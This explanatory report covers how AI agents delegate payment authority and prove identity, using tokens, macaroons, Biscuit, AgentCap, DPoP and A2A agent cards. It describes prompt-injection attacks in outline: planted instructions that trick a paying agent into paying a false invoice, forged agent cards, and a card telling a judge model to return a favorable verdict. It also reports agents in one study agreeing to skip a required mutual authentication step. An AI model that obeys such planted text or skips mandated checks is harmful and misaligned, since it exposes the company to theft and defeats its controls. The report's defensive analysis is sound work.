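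Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them. If a company's director agent shared its payment service token with the agents it passes work to, an agent that opens strangers' documents could do anything at the payment service that the director can do. The service would record every action as the director's, whichever agent took it. The company could not revoke one agent's access without also revoking access for the director and the other agents. A thief who found the token in a log file could use it from another computer until it expired.

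A delegated credential gives an agent part of the user's authority. It should follow the rule of attenuation, which lets an agent narrow the authority it passes to another agent but never widen it. Either a central server issues a narrower token at each handoff, or each agent narrows the token it already holds.

### Asking a server for a new token

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets people give an application limited access to an account without revealing their password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, extended it in 2020 so that a program can trade one token for another. The extension predates today's agents but suits a handoff between them well. Suppose the checker holds the director's token and wants the payer to pay one invoice.

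1. The checker sends the director's token to an authorization server, the program that issues tokens. This "subject token" identifies the person whose authority the new token will carry.
2. The checker can add an "actor token" that identifies the payer. It can also name the service where the payer will use the new token and the rights, called scopes, that the payer needs.
3. The server validates the tokens, applies the company's policy, and issues a new token or refuses.
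4. The payer presents the new token to the payment service.

The standard would also let the payer make this request. But the payer would need the director's broader token to do so, and an attacker who deceived the payer could then misuse that token.

The new token can take two forms. With impersonation, it names only the director, so the payment service cannot tell the payer from the director. With delegation, it names the director as the subject and the payer as the actor. If the payer passes the job on, the server can name the next agent as the current actor and keep the payer in the token as an earlier actor. The director's original token can also list who may act for the director, and the server can check that list before it issues the new token.

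Under the standard, a service must base its access decisions on the token's main fields and the current actor, and treat the list of earlier actors as information only. A payment service that follows this rule could not refuse a request on the grounds that the reader agent had handled the job earlier.

The standard also leaves most limits optional. The checker does not have to identify the payer, name the service or ask for particular scopes, and the server does not have to make the new token narrower than the old one. In the standard's example of delegation, the new token has the same scopes as the user's token and expires 59 minutes after it. The company decides whether the program asking for a token must prove its identity. Jones and colleagues warn that without this proof, anyone with a stolen token could exchange it for others.

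A careful company can configure its server to enforce every one of these limits. But two companies can both follow the standard and provide very different protection, so neither can infer much from the other's compliance. The draft *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard has no common rules for preserving or validating the chain of actors over several exchanges, and proposes six ways to do it. Another draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), proposes a consistent way to represent an agent acting for a person.

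### Limits that a holder can add but not remove

An agent can also narrow what a token permits without contacting a server. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token designed for this purpose, mostly at Google. A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce the right code, and the code does not reveal the key.

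The service that issues the macaroon starts with a secret root key *k*. Each caveat then gets a signature made with the previous signature as the key:

*s*<sub>0</sub> = HMAC(*k*, identifier)

*s*<sub>1</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>0</sub>, caveat 1)

*s*<sub>2</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>1</sub>, caveat 2)

The macaroon carries only the last signature. An agent that holds *s*<sub>2</sub> can use it as the key to sign a third caveat and pass on the result. To remove caveat 2, the agent would need *s*<sub>1</sub>, which it cannot calculate from *s*<sub>2</sub>. When an agent presents the macaroon with a request, the service recomputes the chain from *k*, compares the last signature with the one it received, and checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

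An agent that adds a caveat to a macaroon still has the broader original, so the restriction works only if the next agent never sees that original. If the macaroons were in the agents' conversation and the payer took over that conversation, as it would by default in OpenAI's developer kit, the payer would also receive the checker's broader macaroon. The surrounding software should store the macaroons and attach them to requests, so that no model has to read them.

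Another drawback of macaroons is that verifying one requires the root key, which also lets its holder create macaroons with any rights. This hardly matters when the payment service both issues and checks them, but a company would not want to share the key with its suppliers.

Biscuit, a newer kind of token, avoids this problem with public-key signatures. Its issuer signs the first block with a private root key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the token. Each block's signature also covers the public key for the next block, so a holder with the matching private key can append a block of restrictions offline. Changing or removing a block makes verification fail. In an example from Biscuit's documentation, a token starts with rights to read or write several files. Its holder appends a block that limits the token to reading one file, which increases its size from 249 to 385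 bytes. A service then refuses a request to write to that file or read another one, even though the first block still lists both rights.

Birgisson and colleagues preferred HMAC partly for speed. On their server, one HMAC calculation took about 3 microseconds, while signing with RSA, an older public-key method, took 458 and creating a new pair of RSA keys took 54,000. The difference matters much less for agents, because one call to a language model takes hundreds of milliseconds or more. Public verification is probably worth the extra computation when a chain crosses company boundaries.

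### A grant of 500 euros

Suppose that at 14:00 the payment service gives the checker a macaroon with three caveats: the operation must be a payment, the amount must not exceed €500, and the time must be before 15:00. At 14:05 the checker approves an invoice for €120. It adds two caveats and gives the result to the payer:

*s*<sub>4</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>3</sub>, "amount ≤ €120")

*s*<sub>5</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>4</sub>, "time < 14:15")

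The one-hour grant of €500 has become a ten-minute grant of €120. The table shows how the payment service would treat some of the payer's later requests.

| Time | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14:07 | Pay €120 | Allowed |
| 14:08 | Pay €300 | Refused, because the amount exceeds €120 |
| 14:09 | Pay €300 after adding the caveat "amount ≤ €500" | Refused, because every caveat must hold, including the €120 limit |
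| 14:10 | Pay €300 after deleting the €120 limit | Refused, because the signature no longer matches |
| 14:11 | Change a supplier's bank details | Refused, because this is not a payment |
| 14:12 | Pay €100 to the account on a false invoice | Allowed |
| 14:20 | Pay €100 | Refused, because the grant has expired |

The false invoice passes because the request satisfies all five caveats. The payer is authorized to pay €100 at 14:12, and nothing in the macaroon concerns the truth of the invoice. The checker could add a caveat that names the receiving account, but if it copied the account number from the false invoice, the payer could pay only the thief's account.

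The example also doesn't limit total spending. The service checks each request separately, so the payer could make a €120 payment at 14:07 and several more before 14:15. To limit the total, the service would have to record what the payer has already spent. The checker could also create five macaroons for €120 each, which together would exceed the €500 limit it received.

Birgisson and colleagues provide a stronger restriction, the third-party caveat, which requires fresh proof from another service. The caveat contains a secret key that only the other service and the payment service can decrypt. If the other service's check succeeds, it uses the key to create a second macaroon, and the payer sends both. The company could require proof from its supplier database that the receiving account is on file. The database would add a caveat limiting the proof to the account it had checked, so the payer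 could not reuse it for a different one. This would stop the false invoice unless the fraudster had also changed the database.

Third-party caveats could also let the checker approve payments without being able to make them. In the example, the checker has to hold payment authority before it can pass any on, so a compromised checker could pay a thief directly. The payment service could instead give the payer a macaroon that works only with the checker's proof of approval.

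### Attenuation in a system built for agents

AgentCap, a system that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao introduced in *AGENTCAP* (2026), applies these ideas to AI agents. Whenever an agent proposes to use a tool, a policy engine outside the model decides whether to issue a short-lived signed token for that call. A gateway checks the token before the tool runs. An agent can delegate its token to another agent in the same session if the new "child" token meets five conditions:

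- action<sub>child</sub> = action<sub>parent</sub>
- resource<sub>child</sub> = resource<sub>parent</sub>
- budget<sub>child</sub> ≤ budget<sub>parent</sub>
- expiry<sub>child</sub> ≤ expiry<sub>parent</sub>
- depth<sub>child</sub> < depth<sub>parent</sub>

Depth is how many more times agents may delegate the authority. It must fall at every handoff, so no chain can continue indefinitely.

The budget counts calls rather than money. AgentCap could therefore cut the checker's one-hour grant to ten minutes and a single payment, but these conditions can't lower the limit from €500 to €120. They also can't narrow a right to pay any supplier to a right to pay one, because the resource has to stay the same. Macaroons and Biscuit are more flexible here. The conditions compare each child only with its parent, so by themselves they don't stop a parent from giving several children the full budget each.

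AgentCap also checks where the recipient's account number came from. The company marks some sources as trusted, such as the user's instruction or particular fields in its own records. If the number appears only in untrusted text, the policy engine refuses to issue a payment token. This rule would stop the €100 payment to a thief, as long as nobody had marked the reader's report as trusted. However, the sample banking policy protects only the choice of recipient, so a genuine supplier could still inflate the amount.

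Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on 949 attacks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, without → with AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, without → with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0.0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
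| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0.0% | 73.0% → 69.9% |

Without an attack, AgentCap reduced task completion by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o aimed only to change its written answer, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent. The others used details that the policy had not protected or came through fields not labeled untrusted.

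The large improvement for GPT-5.4 partly reflects a weak starting point. The researchers turned off the model's reasoning, and without AgentCap a third of AgentDojo attacks succeeded, compared with about 3% in ORBIT's tests of the same model. The researchers ran each test once and did not try attackers who adapt to the defense.

AgentCap's designers also compared it with Progent, an earlier system that restricts tool calls. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the two stopped a similar share of attacks, but AgentCap completed 74.9% of users' tasks under attack, compared with 59.6% for Progent. The comparison gave AgentCap an advantage, because its designers wrote its policies after reading the benchmark's tool descriptions and user tasks, while GPT-4o generated Progent's policies during the test. A company would have to write policies of similar quality to get similar results.

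These benchmarks also provide almost no evidence about delegation, because they test one agent at a time. The researchers tested delegation in small controlled scenarios, where AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. They left delegation between agents run by different organizations for future work.

### What common frameworks provide

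Developers who use popular frameworks have to add most of this protection themselves, according to *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, August 2026). The paper holds that an attacker who fully controls an agent's model should still be unable to exceed the authority delegated to that agent. It judges systems by this standard and derives eight requirements from it.

Dantuluri and Sundi examined LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which they count as a fourth framework. By default, the first three met none of the requirements. The table shows their two assessments of MCP, one from their comparison of frameworks and one from their comparison of standards.

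| Requirement | MCP among frameworks | MCP among standards |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent's authority traces back to a person's grant | Partly | Partly |
| Authority can only narrow at each handoff | No | No |
| A token works only for the program that received it | Partly | Partly |
| Tokens expire quickly | Yes | Yes |
| Keys and secrets change automatically | Partly | No |
| Withdrawn authority stops working promptly | Partly | No |
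| A tamper-evident record links each privileged action to its chain of delegation | No | Partly |
| Software outside the model makes the decision | Partly | Partly |

The two assessments differ on three of the eight requirements, and the paper does not explain why. According to both, MCP has no rule for narrowing authority as it passes from one agent to the next.

The evidence varies by framework. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent instead of a live model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP specification. Their finding that the three frameworks lack built-in protection is still credible, because none is meant to be an authorization system. A separate audit by Mellafe Zuvic, which they cite, reached the same conclusion about LangGraph. The finding concerns defaults, so it does not show that a company using these frameworks has left its agents unprotected.

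Implementations can also fall short of a specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers, more than 40% of which offered tools without any authentication. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that had OAuth enabled and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

### A broker between agents and tools

To meet all eight requirements, Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker, a small program that issues a new token at each handoff and checks every tool call. Each token grants narrower authority than the one before it, expires quickly and works only for the program that received it. The broker resisted 11 kinds of direct attack on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens.

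They then simulated a compromised subagent in 2,000 random scenarios. The environment had 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of a tool and a resource. The subagent could take all 8,100 when it held a copy of the main agent's broad token, but an average of only 1.5 with the broker.

Both numbers follow from the setup, because the broad token covered everything and 1.5 was the average size of the tasks the simulation assigned. The experiment therefore confirms that the broker enforced its limits, but it doesn't measure how much the broker would reduce harm in a company. More usefully, it shows that a compromised agent's reach depends on the size of its task, not the size of the company's systems. But even a small reach can be enough for theft, since a thief who deceives the payer needs only one action, the payment.

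Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a security product based on the same principles, and they have not released the broker's code. All the scenarios are synthetic, and none used a live model. Dantuluri and Sundi state that the design also assumes sound workload identity, the short-lived cryptographic identity of a running program. In one test, an attacker who could present the victim's identity was able to use a stolen token.

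### In what sense is the confused deputy "blocked"?

The paper lists the confused deputy among the threats that the broker blocked, but the broker can stop a misuse only if the action falls outside the agent's grant. The paper's definition of the threat includes the sentence "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The broker checks only whether an action is authorized and has no information about what the director intended.

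That is enough in some cases. It would have protected the billing file in Hardy's story, because the customer had no rights to it. In the attack on ServiceNow, a token limited to sorting tickets would have prevented the agents from using the administrator's authority to copy a confidential ticket.

The broker would not stop payment of the false €100 invoice, because the payer's token permits payments of that size. Narrowing the grant further would reduce the possible loss, but the payer must be able to pay somebody. The broker therefore limits the damage a confused deputy can do, but does not prevent the deputy from being tricked. To stop the payment, the company needs evidence about the request itself, such as AgentCap's check on the recipient or proof from the supplier database. Dantuluri and Sundi describe data-flow controls as a complement to their work.

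### Binding a token to its holder

Narrowing a token limits what a thief can do with it, and binding it to a key can prevent the thief from using it at all. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) defines one common method. When the payer requests a token, it signs a short proof with a private key that it never shares, and the authorization server ties the token to the matching public key. The payer then has to sign a new proof for every request, covering the type of request, its web address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. Someone who copies the token from a log file cannot sign these proofs without the private key.

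Another method, mutual TLS, ties the token to the certificate that the program uses for its encrypted connection. Macaroons can similarly include a caveat that requires a signature from a particular key.

When a token is bound to the checker's key, the checker cannot simply forward it to the payer, which lacks that key. An issuer has to create a token for the payer's key and can narrow the authority at the same time. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker works this way and lets only the program to which a token is bound delegate it further.

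Binding does not help if an attacker controls the program that holds the key. For example, malicious code running in a web application can use the application's key without stealing it. Fett and colleagues consider this threat outside the method's scope. Such code can also prepare proofs for later use, but a service can prevent that by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value that the service has just supplied.

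The same problem can arise without any malicious code. If the paying agent is tricked into treating a payment to a thief as part of its task, it signs a valid proof for that payment. The proof also does not cover the amount or the receiving account if these are in the body of the request. DPoP relies on the encrypted connection to protect them in transit.

### Withdrawing authority partway through a task

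Suppose the finance director discovers the fraud at 14:08, but the payer's grant does not expire until 14:15. If the payment service checks only the signature and the caveats, it will keep accepting payments until then. Short lifetimes limit this period, but they do not let the director end it early.

Token exchange can make authority harder to withdraw. Under RFC 8693, an exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling the old one does not automatically cancel the new one. If the director's token led to a one-hour token for the payer, the payer might keep its authority for most of an hour after the director's token stopped working. RFC 8693 acknowledges that passing on the cancellation may be desirable, but leaves it to each implementation.

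To withdraw authority quickly, a service must check information that can change after it issues a token. With macaroons, the service can delete a root key, which invalidates every macaroon derived from it. This is simple but may also stop many honest agents. *Operationalizing Macaroons* describes their use at the cloud company Fly.io, which has one root key for each customer organization. Agents and other programs can narrow their macaroons offline, so Fly.io's central database needs to store little more than the keys and lists of revoked tokens.

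Biscuit also leaves revocation to an outside system, but makes it easier by giving every block a unique revocation identifier, according to the source code published on docs.rs. A service could list the identifier of the checker's block and refuse every token that contains that identifier, including those the checker narrowed for the payer. Tokens from other branches would still work.

Before accepting a delegated token, AgentCap's gateway checks every link back to the original grant and refuses the call if any link has been revoked. It repeats this check on every call, so a token that worked once can fail a minute later.

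A third-party caveat can have a similar effect. If it requires the payer to get a new proof every 30 seconds that the director has not withdrawn the grant, the payer can continue paying for at most 30 seconds after a withdrawal. However, payments also stop whenever the service that issues the proofs is unavailable.

AgentCap can also withdraw authority automatically, using a trust score for each agent. The score starts at 0.8 by default and falls by 30% after a refused request or other anomaly. The first anomaly lowers it to 0.56. The second lowers it to about 0.39, and the agent loses its write access. The third lowers it to about 0.27, and the agent loses all access. This could contain a compromised payer before anyone notices.

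However, an attacker could use the same rule to stop an honest payer from working, interrupting the company's payments without receiving any money. The paper's sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for a payment. If the payer fell for one planted instruction and the policy engine refused the request, its score would then be 0.56, too low for any further payment. Each normal outcome closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so the payer would need 79 normal outcomes to qualify again.

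Withdrawing authority cannot reverse a completed payment, and it can leave a job half done. If an agent loses its authority after ordering steel but before paying the deposit, the company is left with an order it may be unable to complete. Developers therefore have to decide which steps an agent may finish after losing authority and which steps other software should undo.

Messages can also outlast the authority of the agent that sent them. If the company revokes a compromised checker's token, approvals the checker has already sent may still be in the payer's queue, and the payer could act on them if its own token is valid. The company has to find and cancel those approvals separately, which it can do only if it has kept a record of what the checker sent.

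## How does an agent prove its identity to an agent it has never met?

Suppose the steel supplier stops emailing invoices and has a billing agent send them to the company's reader agent over A2A. The reader agent has never dealt with the billing agent, which is run by people outside the company. The tokens that carry authority along the company's own chain don't help, because the company never issued one to the supplier. The reader agent needs evidence that only the supplier's agent could produce.

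### Answering a challenge

The billing agent can provide this evidence with a digital signature. Before the reader accepts an invoice, ordinary code on both sides carries out a short exchange.

1. The reader's software generates a large random number, called a challenge, and sends it to the billing agent.
2. The billing agent's software joins the challenge to the name of the company it is answering, signs the result with its private key and returns the signature.
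3. The reader's software checks the signature against the matching public key.

If *c* is the challenge, *v* is the name of the verifying company and ‖ means "joined to", the exchange looks like this:

*s* = Sign(private key, *c* ‖ *v*)

Verify(public key, *c* ‖ *v*, *s*) = true or false

The challenge has to be new and unpredictable, or an eavesdropper could record an answer and reuse it. If challenges were random four-digit numbers, someone who had recorded the answers to 100 of them could answer about 1% of later ones. With 128 random bits, there are about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible challenges, so a recorded one is extremely unlikely to come up again.

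Including the company's name in the signed message prevents a different trick, in which a fraudster forwards the reader's challenge to the real billing agent and presents the resulting signature to the reader. If the billing agent knows it is answering someone other than the company, it signs that other name and the reader's check fails. The fraudster could still pose as the company to the billing agent, so careful designs have both sides prove their identities and sign details of the connection.

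A successful check shows that the program at the other end can use the private key, but not whose key it is. A fraudster can create a pair of keys in a moment, name a program "steel supplier billing agent" and answer every challenge correctly.

### Who vouches for the key?

The company could ask the supplier for its public key, by phone or in the contract, when it opens the account. This requires no outside party and suits a small number of regular suppliers. But if 1,000 firms all wanted to deal with one another, they would need 499,500 separate exchanges, and more whenever a firm changed its key. Most systems therefore rely on a third party to connect keys with names.

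On the web, that third party is a certificate authority. It signs a certificate stating that a public key belongs to a name, usually a website's domain. The reader's software comes with a list of authorities it accepts, so it can check the supplier's certificate without any earlier contact. The company has to trust every authority on the list, because any of them could wrongly issue a certificate for the supplier's domain. A domain certificate also doesn't distinguish the supplier's billing agent from its sales agent if both use the same domain. A fraudster who registers a similar-looking domain can get a genuine certificate for it.

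Workload identity works at a finer level. SPIFFE, the best-known standard for it, gives each running program a short-lived credential. According to *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), the issuing software first verifies properties of the program that requests one. The supplier's system might confirm that the program is the approved billing software on one of the supplier's own servers, then issue a credential that expires within the hour. An agent that receives the credential has to trust whoever runs that system. This is easy inside one company, where the same people run everything. Two different companies each have to obtain the other's verification keys and decide that the other's checks are good enough. The credential shows which program is running, but Otsuka and colleagues stress that it doesn't guarantee what the program will do next.

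An agent can create its own decentralized identifier (DID) and publish a document listing its public keys, often on a distributed ledger, a shared record that several organizations maintain. Only the holder of the private key can update the document, so the agent can replace an old key without asking a certificate authority. A DID alone is of very little use at a first meeting, because it shows only that the agent controls an identifier it made up. It becomes more useful at later meetings, when the other agent can use it to recognize the same party.

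To say anything more about itself, the agent needs a verifiable credential, a signed statement about the holder of a DID. A chamber of commerce might issue one stating that a certain DID belongs to the steel supplier's billing agent. The agent keeps the credential and presents it to other agents, which can verify it without contacting the chamber. They have to trust that the ledger lists the right public keys and that the chamber's statement is true.

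| Evidence | What a successful check shows | Whom the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Key exchanged in advance | The sender can use the key that the supplier provided | The supplier, and whoever recorded the key |
| Certificate | The sender can use a key that belongs to a named domain or organization | Every certificate authority on the verifier's list |
| Workload identity | The sender is a program that the issuer recognizes | Whoever runs the issuing system |
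| DID alone | The sender controls that identifier | The ledger or server that stores its public keys |
| DID with a credential | An issuer made a particular statement about the sender | The ledger or server, and the issuer |

The "decentralized" in "decentralized identifier" (DID) describes who controls the identifier, and the verifier still depends on other people. Some designs are also less decentralized than the name suggests. The Agent Network Protocol, for example, keeps its DID documents on centrally managed web servers.

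### Two pairs of agents with digital wallets

In *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025) built a working version of the last arrangement in the table. They set up two security domains, representing separate organizations, with two agents in each. One pair used the LangChain framework and the other used AutoGen. Each agent had a digital wallet with its private key and credentials, and a test ledger run by the Province of British Columbia held the public keys.

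Each organization had one agent that issued credentials and another that needed one. The second agent started with a basic credential that did little more than identify it as an agent of that organization. It showed this to the issuer, checked the issuer's credentials in return, and received a richer credential that could describe its role, abilities or permissions. The agents with the richer credentials then met over A2A and checked each other's. They could not have used their basic credentials for this, because neither organization had the key needed to verify the other's.

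Ordinary code created and checked the signatures, since a language model cannot do this itself. But the researchers left the procedure to the model. Its standing instructions described the steps in plain language, and it decided when to send a credential, call the checking tool and move on. The researchers made this unusual choice because a credential in their system can contain free text, which a model can interpret and a simple program cannot, and because a model can adapt the procedure to the situation.

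The researchers ran the credential-issuing process 100 times with each model in each organization, and the meeting between organizations 10 times with each model. All the models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, came from OpenAI. Agents running GPT-4.1 completed nearly every AutoGen run and nearly every meeting over A2A. But the same model had a low completion rate with LangChain despite almost identical instructions, partly because of how LangChain gave the model its tools. Ten runs are too few to establish that the meetings were reliable, since even 10 successes would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 26%.

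Some agents forgot data they had already received and requested it again. Others authenticated each other successfully and then waited indefinitely for more data. Pairs of agents disagreed about which step they had reached. In several runs, the model dropped a required field or misspelled an attribute when passing along a credential, so the signature no longer matched.

Most of these failures were inconvenient but safe. When a credential was altered, the code rejected it, so nobody was accepted under a false name. If the reader agent behaved this way, the supplier's invoice would arrive late, but the company would lose no money.

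One failure was dangerous. One of the two agents failed to authenticate during the issuing process. Their instructions required both sides to be checked, but the agents agreed that checking one was enough and went on to issue a credential. They had skipped part of the cryptographic protocol without anyone breaking it. This happened once in more than 800 runs, but the runs tested reliability without an attacker. A real attacker would try to talk an agent into this kind of compromise, so the low rate is not very reassuring.

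Model calls also took up most of the time, because the agents used a long series of them to read and rewrite bulky credentials that ordinary code could have passed along unchanged. Looking up keys on the ledger and running the checking code took less than 1% of the total.

Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to move this routing into ordinary code. The model would still start conversations, decide which credentials to share and interpret the claims in them. They caution that their results depend heavily on their implementation and don't prove that a model can never run a security procedure. Newer models would probably forget fewer steps. Still, a company gains little by letting a model decide whether to carry out a mandatory check when a few lines of code can stop the process if the check hasn't been done.

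The prototype leaves open how an organization should decide which issuers to trust. The EU's eIDAS regulation provides for official lists of trusted issuers for people and legal entities, and Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues suggest adapting it to agents that act for them. Until something like this exists, an agent may be able to verify that the "Central European Chamber of Steel" signed a credential without knowing whether to trust the chamber.

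### A card that anyone can publish

An agent has to find another agent before it can ask for proof of identity. In A2A, it usually starts with the other agent's card, a file that the provider can publish at a standard location on its website. The protocol does not define how to discover cards, so an orchestrator may also get a card's address from a curated registry or from its own settings.

*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) lists 14 fields in a card under version 1.0 of the protocol, eight of them required. The required fields include the agent's name, description and skills, all of which can contain free text that goes straight into the orchestrator's model. The fields for signatures and for the login methods an agent accepts are optional. A card can therefore comply fully with the standard without offering any cryptographic evidence of who wrote it.

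This makes agent cards easy to forge. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (2025) describes an attacker who publishes a forged card on a malicious domain to impersonate an agent, receive its tasks or steal data. The encrypted connection to that domain would work normally, because the attacker controls the domain. A signature would expose the forgery only if the orchestrator knew the real provider's key and refused unsigned cards. If it accepted unsigned cards, the attacker could leave the signature out.

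In *A2ASecBench*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested how A2A systems withstand six attacks, some of which manipulate the supply chain while others exploit weaknesses in the protocol's logic. Two of the six use agent cards to get a hostile agent admitted. In card spoofing, the attacker impersonates another agent. In capability cloaking, the card misrepresents what an agent can do. Signatures can help against spoofing but not cloaking, because a dishonest owner can sign a false card.

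Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million domains on the public internet and found 310 cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains. Their search could not count agents on private networks or those listed only in private registries. Even so, 310 is a very small number for a protocol that more than 150 organizations support. Agents that find strangers through public cards seem much rarer than the discussion of them suggests, and most A2A traffic may be between parties that already know each other.

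The researchers also built SecCard, which examines a card before the orchestrator uses it. It first checks that the card follows the A2A format, then searches the text for signs of manipulation using fixed rules, and then uses a language model to judge the meaning. They tested it on 660 cards made from real ones, some with attacks inserted and some with harmless changes. The best judging model caught 97.0% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the harmless cards.

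That good result depends on the judging model. On 260 synthetic cards, nine models caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of attacks. The judge also has to read text that an attacker may have addressed to it, and one of the ten kinds of attack in the study is an instruction to return a favorable verdict. As with A-Trust, false alarms could outnumber real catches if attacks were rare.

A card that passes verification still contains only the provider's description of its own agent. In the invoice chain, it is safest to use the supplier's card only to learn how to connect. The company should get the supplier's key and bank account from another source.

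### What should the name refer to?

Cryptography can link a key to a name, but engineers have not agreed on what an agent's name should refer to. Flanagan (2026), a digital identity consultant, reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* on the November 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Identifying agents came up in the OAuth group, the workload identity group (WIMSE) and a session on tracing delegation between agents. Flanagan writes that a joint discussion between the first two groups exposed an old ambiguity. OAuth gives every client program an identifier, but its users have not always been precise about whether the identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy.

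The ambiguity has practical consequences. Suppose the company runs 40 copies of its checker at the end of each month. If all 40 share one identity, a supplier can recognize the checker and build up a record of its conduct. But if an intruder takes over one copy, neither the supplier nor the company can tell it from the other 39, and the company may have to block them all. If each copy has its own identity, the company can block only the compromised one, but the supplier sees 40 new identities every month, with no record for any of them.

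Subagents complicate this further. If a checker creates a subagent to look up an order and closes it 20 seconds later, the supplier might need to know the subagent's name, the checker's name, the company's name or only that somebody authorized the query. Flanagan thinks these are reasonable questions in some circumstances, but that they aren't all about identity and not everyone in a transaction needs every answer.

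Otsuka and colleagues separate four things that people mean by an AI system's identity:

- the model, meaning the trained weights, which many unrelated agents may share
- the agent, meaning a model with particular instructions, tools and credentials
- the workload, meaning one running copy
- the delegated identity, meaning the authority that a person or organization has granted

Under this scheme, the 40 checkers are one agent and 40 workloads. A credential could name both, with a lasting name for the checker and a temporary key for each copy, and a delegated token could add whose authority the copy acts under. This seems the most workable answer for the invoice chain, but a standard would have to ensure that every company in the chain interprets the names the same way.

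There is no complete standard for how an agent proves its identity to an agent it has never met. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026) asked the public whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and whether it should depend on particular hardware, software or organizational boundaries. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

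NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post that drew on those comments, recommends that every agent have its own identifier and credentials, connected to the person or system that operates it. It describes SPIFFE and OAuth as a good starting point for companies, with WIMSE expected to add to them. Consumers' agents are harder, according to the post, because a shop has little control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from the customer if the two share a password. Work on separate login credentials for such agents is at an early stage. In October, NIST published a second post, on design principles, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). The concept paper and the two posts can guide developers, but they don't define a format that two companies' agents could use to recognize each other.

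Otsuka and colleagues reviewed ten standards, drafts, regulations and guidelines in April 2026 and judged only one entry, WIMSE and SPIFFE, ready for production. Even that entry covers only identity and leaves permissions to other systems. An IETF draft called AIMS combines existing standards into a fuller design for agents, but its security sections were unfinished.

Another proposal, an IETF draft, outlines a hierarchy of registries with an identity document for each agent. Anyone can submit an IETF draft, so a draft doesn't indicate agreement. The Decentralized Identity Foundation publishes the protocols that Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues used to request and present credentials. Those protocols are usable now, but they belong to a family of standards originally intended for people's digital identities.

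In a survey cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organizations treated agents as having their own identities. Another 45.6% ran them on shared keys, and the rest let agents use credentials that belonged to people. If the supplier's billing and sales agents share a key, the company can't determine which of them sent an invoice, whatever protocol it uses.

### A thousand agents, one owner

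Cryptographic identity makes a particular agent hard to impersonate, but an attacker can still easily create new ones. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attacker can register valid decentralized identifiers (DIDs) and copy models at negligible cost. One person could then run a thousand agents, each able to answer every challenge correctly, which security researchers call a Sybil attack.

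An attacker who could create many agents would undermine several defenses that depend on counting agents. A rule that tolerates two dishonest agents in a group of ten fails if the attacker can add another 20. Agents with the same owner can also give one another good reports.

Ramil and colleagues propose to link each agent cryptographically to a responsible person, in addition to identifying its model, behavior and keys. A service could then count owners instead of agents, or require a deposit that the owner would lose after misconduct. But the service would then depend on identifying people reliably. The proposal lets people use their existing accounts or simple DIDs, and anyone can create several of either. It would work better with an identity document or another check that is hard to repeat, but somebody would have to do the checking. The researchers object to earlier designs for relying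 on trusted issuers, yet an open system seems to need them for this purpose.

The attack matters less to the invoice chain. A thousand new billing agents can't get paid if the payer sends money only to suppliers that the finance department has approved. Approving each supplier takes work, which makes it harder for an attacker to get many approved.

### What an identifier gives away

Reliable identifiers also make it easier to track the people behind the agents. Flanagan compares this with web tracking but expects agents to reveal more. A log of visits to airline websites suggests that somebody is planning a trip. An agent's request might show that the person has a certain budget, has a medical condition that the flight must accommodate, and is going to a job interview that their employer doesn't know about.

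If an agent uses the same identifier with different services, they could combine what each has seen into a record that no single airline or hotel needs. Even if the agent doesn't reveal its user's name, a single interaction that identifies the user, such as a delivery to a home address, would connect the name to everything else.

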